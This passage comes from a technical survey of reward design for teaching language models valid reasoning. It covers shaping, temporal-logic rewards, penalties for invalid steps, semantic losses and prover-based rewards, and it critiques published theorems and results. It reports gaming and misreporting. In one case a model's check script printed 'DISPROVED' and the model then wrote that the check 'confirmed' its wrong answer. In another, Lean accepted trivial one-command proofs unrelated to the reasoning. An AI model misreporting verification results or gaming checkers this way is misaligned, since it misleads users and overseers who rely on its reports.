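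Shaping does affect a method that credits each step with the rewards that follow it. With $\gamma = 1$, the credit at state $s$ drops by $\Phi(s)$. This amount does not depend on what the model writes next, so the average update stays the same, but the random scatter around that average changes. If the potential is a good forecast of the coming reward, the scatter shrinks and learning needs fewer samples.

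Some simple learners keep a table with a value for every action in every state. For these learners, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping leads to the same updates as starting the table with higher values in states of high potential. In the access example, such a learner might try responses with verified steps first, find that they earn the full reward, and stay with them. Shaping can thus influence which of several equally good policies training finds, but the invariance theorem doesn't predict which one.

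There is evidence that shaping speeds learning, but mostly on other kinds of task. Müller and Kudenko report better sample efficiency on simulated robot tasks, and they argue that errors in a potential only slow learning. Bahrpeyma stresses that the theorems prove that shaping is safe but not that it helps. He cites a few partial results on benefit, including Laud and DeJong's analysis of how shaping shortens the wait between an action and an informative reward. He also describes a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning with neural networks, although a constant makes no difference in the idealized theory.

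*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. In a grid world where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% with reward code that a language model wrote and then revised after seeing training diagnostics. These rewards are heuristic bonuses, and the paper states that they carry no invariance guarantee. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action the agent prefers. On another task, the first version of the generated reward lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%. The strongest evidence that shaping speeds up learning therefore comes from rewards that the theorem doesn't cover.

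A second reply is that the base reward may already require valid reasoning. If it is 1 only when the answer is right and every step the answer depends on is verified, then shaping preserves an optimum worth having. This is correct, but the quality of that optimum depends entirely on the base reward and its checker.

A reward that changes which policies are optimal cannot come with a proof that it preserves them, but a designer can still prove something about the new optimum. For example, a gated reward might give 0 for a wrong answer, 0.8 for a right answer with a faulty step, and 1 for a right answer in which every relevant step is verified. If a fully verified right response exists for a prompt, a policy that maximizes this reward without a KL penalty writes only such responses, because any other response would lower its average reward. This guarantee covers the reasoning as well as the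 answer. Like other training guarantees, it applies only to prompts in the training collection, and "verified" means whatever the checker accepts.

### A claim of invariance that fails the terminal condition

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, use a gated reward of this type and claim the invariance theorem for it. Their reward is

$$r = r_v\,(1 - \alpha + \alpha\, q),$$

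where $r_v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $q$ is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning, and $\alpha = 0.2$. The score comes from a neural network, not a solver. The researchers trained it on pairs of responses with right answers, in which a larger language model had picked the better reasoning, and it agreed with these choices on 88.6% of held-out pairs. Their Theorem 5.1 states that optimizing $r$ "preserves the set of optimal policies" of the outcome reward $r_v$.

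A small counterexample refutes the theorem. Suppose a prompt has two correct responses, with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.5. Both earn 1 under $r_v$, so any mixture of the two is optimal. Under $r$ they earn 0.98 and 0.90, so only the policy that always writes the first is optimal.

The proof sets the potential of a text to its quality score if the answer is right and to zero otherwise, and sums the added rewards over the response. Since the potential of the bare prompt is zero, the sum telescopes to the discounted potential of the finished response. For the theorem to apply, that final potential would also have to be zero, or the same for all responses. Instead, it remains in the sum as the quality bonus. A later part of the proof manipulates the equation for optimal values as if there were always a next action, but there is none at the end of a response. The potential also depends on whether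 the answer will turn out right, which a partial text does not determine.

Without a KL penalty, every policy that is optimal under the gated reward $r$ is also optimal under $r_v$, because any right response earns at least 0.8 and any wrong one earns 0, so the policy gives only right answers wherever one exists. This is weaker than invariance, since some policies that are optimal under $r_v$ are not optimal under $r$, but it is still useful.

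That inclusion holds for a policy that can optimize its response to each prompt independently. A real network may have to trade off performance between prompts, in which case the two rewards can rank models differently. For example, one model might always be right but have poorly rated reasoning ($q = 0.1$), while another is right 90% of the time with well-rated reasoning ($q = 0.9$). The outcome reward scores the first higher, 1 to 0.9, but the gated reward scores the second higher, about 0.88 to 0.82. True potential-based shaping preserves the order of any two policies.

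The experiments do not depend on the theorem. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained three models with up to eight billion parameters on science and mathematics questions, and the gated reward beat the outcome reward alone by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. They say they use the quality score to rank alternative correct responses. This ranking changes the optimal set, so the theorem is false, and the method's benefit, if there is one, comes from that change.

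### Rewards compiled from temporal logic

Shaping takes the base reward as given, but a designer can instead derive the reward from a formal specification. Such a specification can be written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Suppose Alex is standing at the office door. Under the specification, Alex must not use a colleague's card until the door opens, and the door must eventually open.

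The derivation uses an automaton, a small machine that reads events as they happen and tracks the formula's status. Here it has three states. It starts in "waiting", then moves to "satisfied" if the door opens or to "violated" if Alex uses a colleague's card first. The learner's state now combines the situation at the door with the state of the automaton. The reward is 1 when the automaton enters "satisfied" and 0 otherwise.

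With a discount, this reward favours quick success, which is not quite what the formula asks for. Suppose Alex can swipe a worn card that the reader recognizes once in 1,000 tries, or use an old key that opens the door half the time and otherwise breaks and jams the lock for good. Swiping forever opens the door with probability 1, so it is the best policy for the formula. With $p$ for the chance of success per swipe, its discounted value is

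$$p + p(1-p)\gamma + p(1-p)^2\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{p}{1 - \gamma(1-p)}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about 0.09, compared with 0.5 for the key, so a learner that maximizes the reward takes the key. When $\gamma$ is above about 0.999, the learner swipes instead.

For specifications of this kind, a policy that maximizes the discounted reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula, provided the discount $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. With finitely many states and actions, it is enough to consider the finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state. The discounted value of each is at most its probability of satisfying the formula, and approaches that probability as $\gamma$ approaches 1. So when $\gamma$ is above some threshold, a policy with the highest satisfaction probability has a value greater than the satisfaction probability of every policy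 below that maximum. Its value is therefore also greater than theirs.

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening developed this approach for LTL, and in 2019 Hahn and co-authors extended it to the wider class of omega-regular specifications. Formulas that require something to happen infinitely often, such as "the door always eventually reopens", are difficult because no single moment settles them. Hahn and co-authors let the run stop with a small probability whenever the automaton makes a move that counts towards the formula, and give a reward of 1 when it stops this way. A run with infinitely many such moves is then certain to receive the reward, and a run with only a few probably won't if the stopping probability is small enough. This turns the problem back into one of reaching a goal.

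Reward shaping has also been combined with logical specifications. Müller and Kudenko cite earlier work that builds potentials from automata and temporal formulas, so that a learner receives guidance as it moves closer to satisfying a specification.

### The limits of learning from temporal logic

The threshold for the discount $\gamma$ depends on the environment. If the reader recognizes the card once in a million tries, $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.999999. The learner has no access to this probability in advance, so it cannot check whether its discount is close enough to 1.

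Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved a general limit of this kind in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They use a standard criterion called PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct" learning in Markov decision processes). A learner meets it if, after a number of steps that one can bound in advance, its policy is very probably close to the best one. They proved that some learner can meet this criterion for an LTL formula if and only if a finite number of steps, fixed in advance, always settles whether the formula holds.

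The door example shows why. Suppose the reader is either broken or works with a tiny probability $p$ on each swipe. If it is broken, the best policy is to use the key, which succeeds 50% of the time. If it works, the best policy is to keep swiping forever, which is certain to succeed. However many trial swipes the bound allows, $p$ can be so small that all of them will very probably fail even with a working reader. The learner then sees the same evidence in both cases, and whichever policy it chooses has a chance of success 50 percentage points below the best in one of them. This problem disappears if the formula requires the door to open within 100 swipes, because a reader with a tiny $p$ will almost never open it in time, and the key is best in both cases.

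Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) reached similar conclusions in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that no learner has PAC-MDP guarantees for reaching a goal or for staying safe forever, the two simplest kinds of specification. They also showed that no translation of these specifications into discounted rewards is robust, which means roughly that small errors can have large consequences. If the translation leaves the environment unchanged, some LTL formulas have no equivalent discounted reward, even when the reward function has an internal state like the automaton's.

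The positive and negative theorems are compatible. For a fixed environment with finitely many states, a good enough discount exists, and a learner that explores forever can converge to the best policy. But for these formulas, no bound on how long this takes holds for all environments.

Language models avoid the negative results in one respect. A response has a maximum length, so any formula about it, such as one requiring that no step rely on a conclusion before the response has proved it, is settled by the time the response ends. Such formulas belong to the learnable class. The environment is also simple, because the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, so the learner does not have to discover how the environment behaves.

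The assumptions behind the positive theorems fail for other reasons:

- The states are finite but far too many. PAC-MDP bounds grow with the number of states, and the number of possible texts is astronomical. A bound that grows with that number is true and useless.
- Convergence requires the learner to try every action in every state again and again. A language model samples a handful of responses per prompt from its own policy, and training makes that policy more concentrated, so a rare valid derivation may never come up.
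- The convergence proofs for simple learners assume a separate table entry for each state and action. A network has shared parameters, so an update that improves the answer about Alex can worsen the answer about someone else, and training can settle short of the optimum.

The automaton also needs reports of which events have occurred. A sensor can report whether the door is open. In a response, the corresponding event is "this step is valid", which a system can detect only by translating the step into logic and running a solver. The theorems assume these reports are correct.

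## How a penalty for invalid steps changes the probability of error

Unlike potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policies, a penalty for invalid steps deliberately changes them by lowering the reward of every response that contains such a step. A short calculation gives the size of the change. It assumes the checker's verdicts are correct, because a penalty does nothing about errors the checker misses.

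### The optimum under a penalty

Let $v(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ contains an invalid step and 0 if it does not, and let training subtract a penalty $\lambda$ in the first case. For a single prompt, the objective with the KL penalty becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y) - \lambda v(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The policy that maximizes it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda v(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

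where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on training language models from human feedback, states this formula for a general reward. To prove it, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(y) - \lambda v(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*).$$

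The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* rewrites the objective in the same way for $\beta = 1$.

Suppose that all responses to the prompt earn the same reward apart from the penalty. Dividing the total probability of the invalid responses by that of the valid ones gives

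$$\text{odds of violation under } \pi^* = e^{-\lambda/\beta} \times \text{odds of violation under } \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

If the reference policy writes an invalid step in 20% of its responses, the odds are 0.25 and the optimum looks like this:

| $\lambda/\beta$ | Odds shrink by a factor of | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 150 | 0.17% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
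| 20 | 490 million | 5 in 10 billion |

The violation rate falls very fast but never reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive. At the rate in the third row, a system that answers a million questions would give about 11 flawed responses.

In theory, the coefficients used in practice give a far lower violation rate than this. With a penalty of 1 and Chu's $\beta$ of 0.004, the ratio is 250 and the optimal violation rate is about $10^{-109}$. No test could confirm a rate that low, and no training run could reach it by sampling, for reasons given below.

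The formula also implies that the violation rate can rise despite the penalty when fallacies lead to correct answers. Suppose that a model's valid derivations stop at "uncertain" and earn nothing, while a fallacy leads it to the right answer and a reward of 1 before the penalty. This multiplies the odds of violation by $e^{(1-\lambda)/\beta}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 148, so the violation rate rises from 20% to 97% at the optimum.

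The penalty can leave errors likely on questions where the reference policy almost never reasons validly. If only one response in a million is valid, the odds of violation start at a million to one. A ratio $\lambda/\beta$ of 10 reduces them to about 45 to one, so the optimal policy still writes an invalid step 98% of the time. If no valid response exists, every response receives the same penalty, which cancels out of the formula and has no effect. A designer can avoid this by accepting a bare "I cannot tell" as a valid response.

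### Errors over many steps

A model can have a 20% violation rate even when nearly all of its steps are valid. If each step has a 99% chance of being valid and errors are independent, a 20-step response has a $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, chance of containing no errors, and a 100-step response has a 37% chance. For 99% of 20-step responses to be free of errors, each step must be valid about 99.95% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster in hard problems, so the share of flawed responses can be lower than this calculation suggests, but the flawed ones then contain more errors.

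If training subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for each invalid step and the steps are independent, the penalty multiplies the odds of error at every step by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. When $\lambda/\beta = 5$, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.007%, and the share of 20-step responses with at least one invalid step falls from 18% to 0.14%.

### A penalty larger than any gain

The strongest argument for penalties drops the KL term, which keeps the violation rate above zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 2, a response with an invalid step totals at most −1 and a valid response totals at least 0. As with the gated reward, an optimal policy then never writes an invalid step, so a finite penalty makes the optimal violation rate exactly zero, provided that each prompt has a valid response.

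Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a general version for automatically controlled machines, such as a robot that must never fall. The decisive mistake may come some time before the failure, so the penalty must outweigh whatever reward the machine can collect in between. They prove that if the time from mistake to failure has an upper limit, some finite penalty is sufficient, and every larger penalty also works.

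If training discounts future rewards, a delay between an invalid step and its penalty can make the required penalty very large. Suppose the discount is 0.99 per token and a checker runs at the end of a response, 500 tokens after the invalid step. When the model writes that step, the penalty counts for only about 1/150 of its nominal size. Training without a discount avoids this problem.

The argument is correct and has some practical support: the 2021 paper cites a benchmark of simulated robots on which simple penalties did better than algorithms built to respect constraints. But applying it to language models has two drawbacks. Dropping the KL term makes the model more likely to collapse onto a few responses, which the term is meant to prevent. And a network that samples freely never gives a token zero probability, so it can approach the violation-free optimum but not reach it.

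*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, suggests a way around the second drawback. It adds a bonus for entropy, which rewards keeping the choice of action unpredictable. Up to a constant, this is the KL penalty with a reference policy that gives all actions equal probability. The paper confirms that no finite penalty then removes violations entirely, but proves that a large enough one pushes the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen limit. It also proves that a policy which always takes the optimal policy's most probable action is exactly safe once the penalty passes a finite threshold.

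The same reasoning applies to text if the reference policy gives every token some probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the most probable token has a probability of at least 1 in 50,000. If every token that would complete an invalid step has a lower probability than that, a model that always writes the most probable token never completes one. At the optimum, a finite penalty therefore rules out invalid steps when the model chooses tokens this way.

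### Why training may not reach the optimum

Neither paper proves that training produces the policy it describes. The 2021 paper states that it does "not tackle the issue of approximation errors". For language models, the gap between the described policy and the trained one is wide, because the model learns only from the responses sampled during training.

Suppose that a policy writes an invalid step in one response out of 100,000. The chance that 10,000 training samples contain no such response is $(1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000}$, about 90%. In that case no response receives the penalty, so a penalty of a million produces the same updates as a penalty of zero.

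Even a learner that could compute its average update exactly would slow down as violations became rare. Suppose there are only two possible responses, a valid derivation and a fallacy with probability $p$. In plain gradient ascent on the reward, each update lowers the log-odds of the fallacy by an amount proportional to $\lambda p (1-p)$, which shrinks as the fallacy becomes rarer. Once $p$ is small, $1/p$ grows by a roughly constant amount per update, so going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 takes about a hundred times as many updates as going from 20% to 1 in 1,000. The exponential in the formula for the optimum describes only the final probability, not how quickly training approaches it.

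A larger penalty $\lambda$ doesn't necessarily make errors less likely. If one response in a GRPO group of eight is invalid and all eight are otherwise equal, the invalid one receives a credit of −2.65 and each of the others 0.38, whatever the value of $\lambda$. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which grows in proportion to $\lambda$.

A huge penalty for one response makes the differences between the other rewards matter much less. Suppose four responses are right and earn 1, three are wrong and earn 0, and one contains an invalid step and receives −100. The average reward is −12, so each right answer is 13 above the average and each wrong one is 12 above. Each wrong answer therefore receives 92% as much positive credit as a right one, and the update makes both more likely. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, describes the general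 problem that large penalty coefficients can amplify the variance of the updates and lead to overly conservative behaviour.

Training can still lower the rate of violations that it never samples, because all responses depend on the same parameters. A model that stops denying the antecedent in questions about engineers may also stop doing so in questions about managers. How far this carries over does not follow from the derivation and has to be measured.

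### Limits on the average cost

Choosing $\lambda$ by hand is awkward, because the right value depends on the other rewards and on $\beta$. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer choose a tolerated violation rate $d$ instead and find the penalty automatically. The problem becomes to maximize the average reward subject to $\mathbb{E}[v(y)] \le d$, and the usual method adjusts the penalty, now called a Lagrange multiplier, as training goes on:

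$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{v} - d)\big).$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the share of violations in the latest batch of responses and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises when violations exceed the tolerated rate and falls when they are below it. In the example with a 20% reference rate and equal rewards, a 1% limit corresponds to a $\lambda/\beta$ of about 3.2.

The limit applies to the average over prompts and responses. A 1% limit therefore allows a model that reasons correctly on 99 of 100 prompts and always commits a fallacy on the other, as well as a model that errs 1% of the time on every prompt. A separate limit for each prompt would exclude the first model, but it would still limit only the probability of error, so any single response could still be wrong.

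Setting the limit at zero brings back the earlier difficulties, and the multiplier can then only rise. No finite multiplier eliminates violations at the regularized optimum, so in theory it grows forever. In practice, it stops growing once violations are too rare to appear in the batches.

Even the right multiplier doesn't ensure that the risk limit holds. In an example from *Safe Value Functions*, an agent can stay put and earn nothing, or take an action that earns a reward and leads to failure. The best policy within the limit takes the risky action 10% of the time. With the multiplier that matches this limit, the risky action's expected gain equals its expected penalty, so every policy scores the same, including the one that always fails. For language models, the KL term removes this ambiguity because it leaves exactly one optimum for each value of $\lambda$.

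### Logic as a differentiable loss

When a network's outputs are simple enough, training can compute the probability of a violation directly, without sampling. Suppose a network answers two yes-or-no questions about an employee, and gives yes a probability of 0.9 for "is an engineer" and 0.6 for "has access". The rule that engineers have access fails only if the first answer is yes and the second is no. If the network draws the two answers independently, this happens with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the answers obey the rule with probability 0.64.

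Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define the semantic loss as the negative logarithm of this probability, here about 0.45. Training reduces the sum of the network's ordinary loss and a weighted semantic loss. They prove that, up to a constant factor, the semantic loss is the only function that satisfies a list of natural requirements, which imply that logically equivalent formulas must have the same loss. Older methods that replace "and" and "or" with arithmetic operations don't meet this condition, because their loss depends on how the formula is written.

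The semantic loss includes every possible output, even those that sampling would probably miss, so a violation with probability 1 in 100,000 still affects each update a little. But the loss is a penalty with a finite weight, and it reaches zero only if the probability of a violation is zero.

The loss also measures whether answers are consistent with a rule, not whether they are true. In the example, the network can lower its loss either by raising its probability that the employee has access or by lowering its probability that the employee is an engineer. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, prevent the second with a version of the rule that fixes the answer about being an engineer at its known value.

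They applied the loss to language models by asking questions such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and using the probability of "yes". They trained on facts about seven entities and tested on 85 others. For Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, training raised the share of implications its answers satisfied from 83% to 99%, counting only implications whose premise it accepted. A method that corrects the same model's answers with a solver reached 91%.

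The results depended heavily on the choice of rules. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a larger model, on implications alone, it became almost perfectly consistent on implications, but its score for giving opposite answers to a statement and its negation fell from 0.34 to 0.01. When they trained it on both kinds of rule together, its average over six measures of accuracy and consistency rose from 0.41 to 0.80. They point out that the results also depend on the question format and that wrong rules can make a model worse. The loss treats the answers as independent given the model's internal state, which can bias what the model learns.

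Free text is much harder because the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Even computing the probability that a certain word appears at position 50 requires summing over every possible text of 49 tokens. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) therefore use an approximation in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*. They sample a response, compute how probable each alternative token would be at each position if the rest stayed fixed, and then treat the positions as independent. The resulting loss mainly penalizes violations close to the sampled response, so the problem of unseen violations partly returns.

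They also tried the method on GPT-2, an early language model, with a list of offensive words as the constraint. A separate classifier judged 25 continuations of each prompt. It found at least one toxic continuation for 34.1% of prompts with the original model, 14.1% after fine-tuning on non-toxic text the model had generated, and 9.8% when that training included the loss. Blocking the listed words in the original model lowered the rate to 27.9%, since text can be toxic without containing any of them.

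Constraints on whole sequences of events can be added to the loss in a similar way. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues do this in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). They turn a temporal formula into an automaton, build a smooth version of it that can process probabilities, and use sampled sequences to estimate the chance of satisfying the formula. They trained a Decision Transformer and a Trajectory Transformer, which both predict sequences of states and actions, to move an agent through a small grid with bombs and goals. The table gives the share of test outputs that satisfied the constraint in this and the earlier experiments. The last three rows use the best weight for the loss.

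| Work | Constraint | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Edges form a path on a 4×4 grid | 7.0% | 69.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Output ranks four kinds of sushi | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Sudoku rules, ten cells missing | 22.4% | 28.2% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Edges form a path on a 12×12 map | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| Calanzone and colleagues | Implications, Macaw-Large | 83% | 99% |
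| Ansarifard and colleagues | Avoid bombs, Decision Transformer | 0% | 100% |
| Ansarifard and colleagues | Avoid bombs, Trajectory Transformer | 35.3% | 49.9% |
| Ansarifard and colleagues | Avoid bombs and reach a goal, Trajectory Transformer | 1.8% | 4.7% |

The loss helped in every row, sometimes by a lot, yet in six of the eight rows at least a fifth of the outputs still broke the constraint. The only perfect score came from one network in one small grid world, and it depended on the weight of the loss. With a weight of 0.4 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, the Decision Transformer kept hitting bombs. At 0.6 it avoided them all but never reached a goal, and it managed both only at 0.8. A model can satisfy a rule that forbids something by doing nothing, just as it can avoid invalid steps by answering "uncertain" every time.

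The benefit also depends on how often the network breaks the rule to begin with. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) compares networks with and without the semantic loss on 18 tasks. On average, the loss changed F1, a measure of accuracy, by at most 0.02. The gains were largest on the most constrained tasks, such as Sudoku, where F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15. On several simpler tasks, the network satisfied the constraint more than 98% of the time even when trained without this loss. The semantic loss is then close to zero and adds little to the training signal, so the remaining violations are the hardest to remove.

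## Theorem provers and solvers as the source of reward: methods and results

A semantic loss needs outputs simple enough for the training software to compute the probability that they violate a constraint. For free text, several groups sample responses, run a solver or theorem prover on the steps, and turn the results into a training signal. The motivation is that Cao and colleagues found that formal checking disproves 39.3% of steps in reasoning chains with right answers and 52.4% in chains with wrong ones.

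### Counting disproved steps

The paper describes the count only briefly, as a formal verification analysis of chains that current language models had generated. It doesn't name the models, give the number of chains, or explain how the count treated steps that the software could not translate into logic.

An example in the paper shows why this matters. Alice scores higher than Bob, Charlie scores lower than Alice, and Diana scores higher than Charlie. The question is whether Bob or Diana scores higher, and the natural-language chain concludes that Diana does. The premises allow either order, so they neither prove nor refute this conclusion. It would therefore be included in a count of steps with a counterexample but not in a count of refuted steps.

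The meaning of "disproved" also varies in the method that Cao and colleagues go on to develop. The model writes a short Python script for each step, which calls Z3 and prints a verdict. One published script, about a demand curve in economics, searches for a counterexample and treats "unsat" as proof. Another, about perfect cubes, prints "PROVED" when the solver returns "sat". Both conventions can be legitimate, since the second suits a claim that some number with a given property exists, but the printed verdict depends on how the model wrote the script.

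The paper's evidence that steps improve during training has the same problem. Another language model labelled the steps from the execution logs, and the share labelled "satisfiable" rose from 14.7% at update 20 to 16.9% at update 40 and 17.0% at update 60. Cao and colleagues take "satisfiable" to mean formally proven correct, but in a search for counterexamples it would mean that the step had failed.

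In a better documented count, Z3 found a counterexample for 39% of the steps it could decide. The steps came from the saved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responses that Zhang and colleagues used to compare Z3 with Isabelle. The count combines right and wrong answers, and outputs from before and after training, so its close match with 39.3% is a coincidence. It does avoid errors from a separate translation program, because the model itself wrote each conclusion as a formula.

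### A solver as a tool, with a reward for the answer

Cao and colleagues train a model to interleave ordinary reasoning with these scripts. A sandbox runs each script and returns the output before the model continues, so the model can revise a step that failed. The first of two training stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original reasoning chains, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote them with scripts and predicted what each script would print. The researchers ran the scripts and kept an example if the output matched the prediction, or if the difference was harmless and the prose could be rewritten to fit the actual output. This left 14,117 examples.

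The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 3,525 harder problems. For a response in the right format, the reward is

$$R = \underbrace{1 - (\text{small charges for stray tags and extra tool calls})}_{\text{structure}} \; + \; \begin{cases} 3 - (\text{small charge for length}) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -3 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A clean response earns about 4 with a right answer and −2 with a wrong one, and malformed responses earn less than either. No term in this formula depends on a solver's verdict, despite the abstract's claim that the method "actively penalizes intermediate fallacies". A response with the right answer earns the same reward whether all its scripts print "PROVED" or all print "DISPROVED". Running more than three scripts lowers the reward.

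The solver therefore influences training only indirectly, through its screening of the worked examples and through its output, which is part of the text the model continues from. The model can ignore that output. In one of the paper's failure cases, the problem was to find the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27. The model answered 81, its script printed "DISPROVED", and the model then wrote that the check had "confirmed that 81 works perfectly". The researchers blame a rule in an early version that required a verdict after every module of reasoning. Scores on mathematics improved after they dropped the rule and let the model calculate directly where that was simpler.

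After both stages, a model with seven billion parameters had an average answer accuracy of 51.9% across six benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for the same model trained on the same problems without scripts. Most of this gap was already present after the fine-tuning stage, when the scores were 49.8% and 36.3%. Because scripts also do arithmetic and algebra, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of checking logic from the benefit of help with calculation. The paper reports that 39.3% of steps were disproved but gives no comparable figure after training.

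### LogicReward: choosing examples with a theorem prover

In *LogicReward*, Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025) use the theorem prover Isabelle to score complete responses, then train on the best ones. They took about 6,000 questions from eight sets of logic and language-inference problems and collected eight responses to each, five from Qwen3-8B and three from GPT-4o. Each step in a response lists its premises, any implicit assumption it relies on, and its conclusion.

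The score of a step has two parts. The first, premise validity, measures whether the premises a step cites come from the question. Software converts each cited sentence and each given premise into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computes the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Each cited sentence gets its highest similarity to any given premise, and the step gets the average of these values. The calculation doesn't check logic, so "Alex is a manager" and "Alex is not a manager" may score as very similar because they share almost all their words. A step that correctly builds on an earlier conclusion can also lose points, because the formula compares its premises only with those given in the question.

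The second part, logic validity, comes from Isabelle when possible. A language model translates the step into Isabelle's formal language, and then

$$\text{Logic}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the translation parses and Isabelle proves the step} \\ 0 & \text{if the translation parses and Isabelle does not} \\ \text{average token probability} & \text{if the translation does not parse.} \end{cases}$$

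In the last case, the score uses the language model's confidence in its own wording instead of a proof. Suppose the fallacy about Alex, that he lacks access because he is not a manager, quotes its premises word for word. If the translation parses, Isabelle rejects the step, which scores 0 for logic and 0.5 overall. If the translation contains a syntax error and the model's tokens had an average probability of 0.9, the same fallacy scores 0.95 overall, almost as much as a proved step.

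For a response with $n$ steps, the total is in effect

$$\text{LogicScore} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{Premise}(s_i)+\text{Logic}(s_i)}{2} \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\cdot\text{Outcome},$$

where Outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer scores at least 0.5 whatever its steps are like, and a wrong one scores at most 0.5. If any of the eight responses is right, the top score goes to a right one, and the prover's verdicts help decide which.

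The highest-scoring response to each question becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses also form a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Isabelle runs only while the researchers build the data set, and the model never receives a reward for a step it has just written. Xu and colleagues say that scoring responses during reinforcement learning would be slower.

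For Qwen3-8B, the reported average accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.5%. Accuracy fell on two of the eight benchmarks, from 100.0% to 99.6% on ProntoQA and from 67.9% to 63.2% on LogiQA, a set of civil-service exam questions. Each benchmark has at most 300 test questions, so chance alone could explain these drops. Accuracy rose on the other six by between 1.8 points and 26.2 points, with the largest gain on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people. The plain means of the eight scores are 81.2% and 86.9%, which differ from the reported averages, and FOLIO alone accounts for more than half of the gain in the plain mean. For the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose on all eight benchmarks, and the reported average went from 60.4% to 71.4%.

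Xu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with other ways of scoring the same kind of data:

| Source of the score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| LogicReward | 71.4% |
| A learned reward model that scores each step | 66.0% |
| Average token probability | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 60.2% |

All four had access to the answer key. When the researchers removed it, LogicReward's lead over average token probability shrank from 7.1 points to 1, so Isabelle's verdicts and the similarity measure together did little better than the model's own confidence. With the key, dropping logic validity from the score lowered performance by 8.9 points.

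The evidence on the reasoning itself is thin. The researchers sampled 100 correct answers and judged by hand whether the reasoning was sound. Their model scored 11 points higher than Qwen3-8B and 25 points higher than a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. With a sample of 100, the 11-point gap could be due to chance. The researchers don't report whether the graders knew which model had written each response, or what share of steps Isabelle accepts after training.

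### PRoSFI: a full reward only if every step passes

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, use a theorem prover in reinforcement learning. They first asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write a complete Lean proof after its ordinary reasoning, but it earned the full reward on only 13.8% of hard problems. The proofs that Lean accepted were often a single command to simplify the goal, with no visible relation to the reasoning they were supposed to confirm.

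Their method, PRoSFI, asks for less. The model writes its reasoning in ordinary language and then lists the steps in a fixed format. Each entry has an identifier, the premises or earlier steps it depends on (at most four), the name of a rule, and a conclusion written as a formula. The model doesn't have to prove anything. Software turns each entry into a small problem of its own, and a prover tries to derive the conclusion from the listed dependencies. The last conclusion must match the chosen answer. The reward for the whole response is

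$$R = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{right answer, and every step passes} \\ 0.3 & \text{right answer, but some step fails} \\ 0.1 & \text{right format, wrong answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

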